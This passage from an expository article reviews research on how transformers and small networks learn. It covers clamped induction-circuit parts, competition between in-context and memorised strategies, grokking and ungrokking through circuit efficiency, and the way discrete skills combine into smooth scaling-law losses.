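| What they clamped | What the network still had to learn | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer attention to the previous token | Everything else | Sudden drop, much as before |
| Carrying forward | Matching and copying | Sudden drop, but sharper |
| Copying | Carrying forward and matching | Short plateau, then a fast drop |
| Carrying forward and copying | Matching | Nearly exponential |
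| Carrying forward and matching | Copying | Smoothly exponential |

The plateau disappeared or nearly disappeared when the network had only one job left to learn. Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits interact to produce the sudden drop in loss. Earlier explanations had focused on how the network finds the right position, and many researchers assumed that copying was easy to learn.

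The clamped runs show how the network learns matching and copying separately, but no run isolated the first layer's role in the same way. The decomposition explains why the loss drops suddenly, but the researchers did not combine the separate curves into a numerical prediction of when the full network's loss would drop.

It does explain why some changes to the data delay the drop. With more characters, the full network learned later and matching took longer, but copying did not, which makes sense because the network had to tell more characters apart. With more labels, the full network also learned later, but copying became much slower and matching did not. Without clamping, both changes look like the same delay. The main results held across five initialisations, though in some of these runs the network learned 15 labels as quickly as 10.

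Clamping a layer's weights can make the results depend on the random seed. Singh and colleagues tried the simplest method, which is to take the first layer from a trained network, freeze it and train a new second layer. The second layer learned much faster if both layers had started from the same seed than if the first layer came from a run with a different seed. Both first layers worked well, but they stored the information differently, and the second layer's starting weights were better suited to the first layer from the same seed. The researchers therefore fixed activations instead of weights.

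Clamping part of a network can also change the solution it learns. When one second-layer head was forced to attend only to the wrong label and the other heads were left free, the network learned to copy both labels and subtract the wrong one. It did not learn this method in ordinary training with five labels. So a part that learns smoothly in an artificial setting may not be the part that would have formed in ordinary training.

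### Strategies that share weights

In the a·b·c model, fixing one factor always makes the others easier to learn, but parts of a real network can help and hinder each other at the same time. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues found two strategies that do both.

They again used a two-layer transformer and pairs of characters and labels. This time there were 12,800 classes of character, and each class kept the same label throughout training. The network could still copy the label from the sequence (the in-context strategy), but it could also memorise each class's label and choose that label if it appeared in the sequence (the memory strategy).

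To find out which strategy the network used, the researchers tested it on sequences with the two labels swapped. The in-context strategy gives the swapped label, while the memory strategy gives the label from training. The in-context strategy dominated at first. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the network used a mix of the two, and after that the memory strategy dominated.

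Both strategies used the same second-layer heads. The change happened in the first layer, where heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to their own position. The researchers took checkpoints from throughout training and replaced each one's second layer with the second layer from the end of training. For checkpoints after the initial plateau, this made little difference, even when the network was still using the earlier strategy.

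The strategies therefore competed for the first layer but shared the second, and the shared layer made the in-context strategy much easier to learn. When Singh and colleagues trained a new network on data that only the in-context strategy could solve, it got stuck on a long plateau. When they gave it the finished second layer from the ordinary run, it learned quickly.

That second layer had passed through an in-context stage earlier, which might have explained why it helped. So the researchers repeated the test with second layers from a run in which only the memory strategy could work. Layers taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training still helped the in-context strategy develop, but earlier and later ones did not. Once the memory strategy had fully formed, switching to data that allowed both strategies did not bring the in-context strategy back.

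Training each strategy alone would lead to a wrong prediction about the full run. The in-context strategy was slow to learn when trained alone, but it appeared first in the full network because training towards the memory strategy also built something useful for the in-context strategy.

The researchers captured this behaviour in a model with four lists of numbers, a, b, c and d. The first strategy needs a, b and c to be right, and the second needs d, b and c. If E_1 and E_2 are their squared errors, the loss is

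L = (E_1 + μ)·E_2 + α·|a|²·|d|².

The factors b and c stand for the shared second layer, while a and d stand for the two uses of the first layer. The last term penalises keeping both a and d, and α sets the size of the penalty. Either strategy alone can bring the first term to zero when μ is zero, but only the second can when μ is positive. The researchers also made d eight times as long as a, so that it would take longer to learn. In simulations with μ = 0.1, the first strategy appeared quickly and then faded, as in the transformer.

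With μ = 0, the first strategy stayed, which suggested that the in-context strategy would last in a real network if it could do the task as well as the memory strategy. It was at a disadvantage partly because it had to match two different images of the same character. When Singh and colleagues used identical images, the in-context strategy persisted. It also persisted in a 12-layer transformer, although it had not completely faded there by the end of the ordinary run either. The model of the parts correctly predicted the effect of changing the data, which is better evidence for it than its fit to the original run.

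### Circuits that take over late

Competition between parts may also explain grokking. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained a network with 1,000 hidden ReLU neurons on inputs of 40 numbers, each +1 or −1. The target was the product of three of them. The network fitted its 1,000 training examples early and generalised much later.

At different points in training, the researchers removed neurons from smallest to largest for as long as the network's predictions stayed the same. Before the network generalised, its predictions depended on many neurons. Afterwards, six or eight were enough in each of five runs. Those neurons had grown rapidly just before test accuracy jumped, while weight decay shrank the rest.

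Eight neurons could compute the product if each recognised one of the eight combinations of signs, and the researchers found a way to do it with six. Because these neuron counts matched those in the networks, they suspected that the networks used one of these methods, but they did not confirm it. Four neurons can also compute the product, so the networks were not simply converging on the smallest solution.

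Merrill and colleagues picked out the important neurons from the finished network. On average, these neurons were about the same size as the others until shortly before the jump, so their size did not show which neurons would become important. Testing whether the small group could have learned alone would require a lottery-ticket experiment on it, which the paper does not report. The paper therefore shows that one group replaced another, but not that either learned separately.

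The early network also did more than memorise. In a separate experiment, small transformers answered some new modular addition questions correctly before they learned modular addition, which happened late in training. Their early accuracy matched the proportion of questions they could have answered by swapping the two numbers and recalling the answer from training. Dividing a network into "memorising" and "generalising" circuits therefore leaves out some of what it has learned.

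*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes a reason why one circuit replaces the other. A circuit is more efficient if it can produce equally confident answers with smaller weights, and weight decay favours efficient circuits. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, while a general rule needs weights of about the same size however many examples there are. Memorising is therefore more efficient when there is little data, but the general rule becomes more efficient once there is enough, even if the network takes longer to learn it.

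This explanation predicts that a network could lose a general rule it had already learned. When the researchers continued training such networks on much smaller sets of examples, test accuracy fell, often to nearly zero. They call this ungrokking. Some networks also settled at middling test accuracy when the amount of data was near the point where the two circuits should be equally efficient.

However, the amount of data alone did not predict the outcome. A network trained from scratch on about 2,000 examples of modular addition reached a test accuracy of about 70%. Networks that had already generalised kept about the same accuracy when their training data was cut to 800 to 1,000 examples. One possible reason is that a network starting from scratch can first find an inefficient version of the general rule. The paper suggests this explanation for a run that stayed at middling accuracy for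 a while before generalising fully. Efficiency may therefore determine which circuit training favours, while the starting point still affects which versions it finds.

### Discrete skills and smooth losses

Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that large language models learn many discrete skills, starting with the ones needed most often. Each skill may appear suddenly, but adding up many of them gives a smooth curve. This would explain why the models usually improve smoothly during training even if they acquire separate parts.

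Suppose each prediction needs one skill, and the share of predictions that need the k-th most common skill is proportional to 1/k². A model with the first ten skills fails on 5.8% of predictions, and a model with the first 100 fails on 0.6%. Ten times as many skills cut the errors to about a tenth, so the average error follows a smooth curve called a power law, even though the model either has each skill or lacks it.

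In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) analysed this kind of learning for artificial tasks made of many separate problems. They represented each skill as its own mathematical function and derived formulas for when each skill emerges and how the total loss falls with more training, data or model size. Researchers know the skills in such a model in advance, but nobody has a comparable list for ordinary language.

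A further difficulty is that predicting one word may depend on several skills. Michaud and colleagues called such cases polygenic, by analogy with traits that depend on many genes. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduced a method to separate the skills by dividing the loss both by example and by direction of movement through the space of weights.

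Suppose that, between two checkpoints, the weights move by 0.1 in one direction and 0.2 in another. If the slopes of the loss on one example are −2 and 0.5 in these directions, the first movement changes the loss by about −0.2 and the second by about +0.1. The total change is −0.1, which does not reveal that the two movements had opposite effects. In general, the change in loss on an example is approximately

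Σ_b (b·∇L)·(b·Δw),

where b runs over the chosen directions, ∇L is the gradient for that example and Δw is the change in the weights. Kangaslahti and colleagues added a correction for the curvature of the loss. They chose directions in which the loss curved most steeply at successive checkpoints, and discarded those that had not lowered the average loss by the end of training. Finally, they grouped examples whose loss had changed in similar ways along each direction.

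They tested the method on a small transformer that added three-digit numbers. Its total loss had flattened by step 1,000. Grouping examples by direction found a group that relied on carrying a 1 from the previous column. Grouping them by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but missed this group.

| What they used to group the examples | Largest share of carries in a group | Groups with a late breakthrough |
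|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss curve | 51% | 0% |
| Loss change due to each weight | 79% | 2% |
| Loss change along each direction | 97% | 36% |

For the last column, the researchers define a breakthrough as the moment when the curve bends most sharply, and count it as late if it comes after step 1,000 on average for the group. Even a smooth curve has a sharpest bend, so this figure does not establish that a third of the groups improved suddenly. The plots are better evidence of sudden change, since some groups clearly changed abruptly along one direction while their total loss fell smoothly. The carry figure describes only the best group each method found.

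In a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 retained directions had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group involved predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, phrases that rename a noun and similar phrases in lists showed opposite changes in loss, probably because the two kinds of phrase were competing for the same weights.

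The researchers started with automatic labels and refined them by hand. For each direction, they also left out the examples on which it had raised the loss, which were about half of the examples on average. Some directions may combine several skills. The method needs frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, so they tested it only on small models.

Artificial tasks make it easier to check whether the groups correspond to real skills. In *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025) train a small transformer on tasks with known rules, including one where it must infer missing steps and another where it must combine simple rules. Researchers then know which examples belong to each rule, and can compare these sets with the order in which the model learns the examples.

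Kangaslahti and colleagues derive their directions from checkpoints of the run they are explaining, so the directions cannot be used to forecast that run, and another seed may produce different ones. The method also does not train any part alone, so a late improvement along one direction could depend on earlier changes along others, just as the in-context strategy depended on a second layer that another strategy had helped to build.
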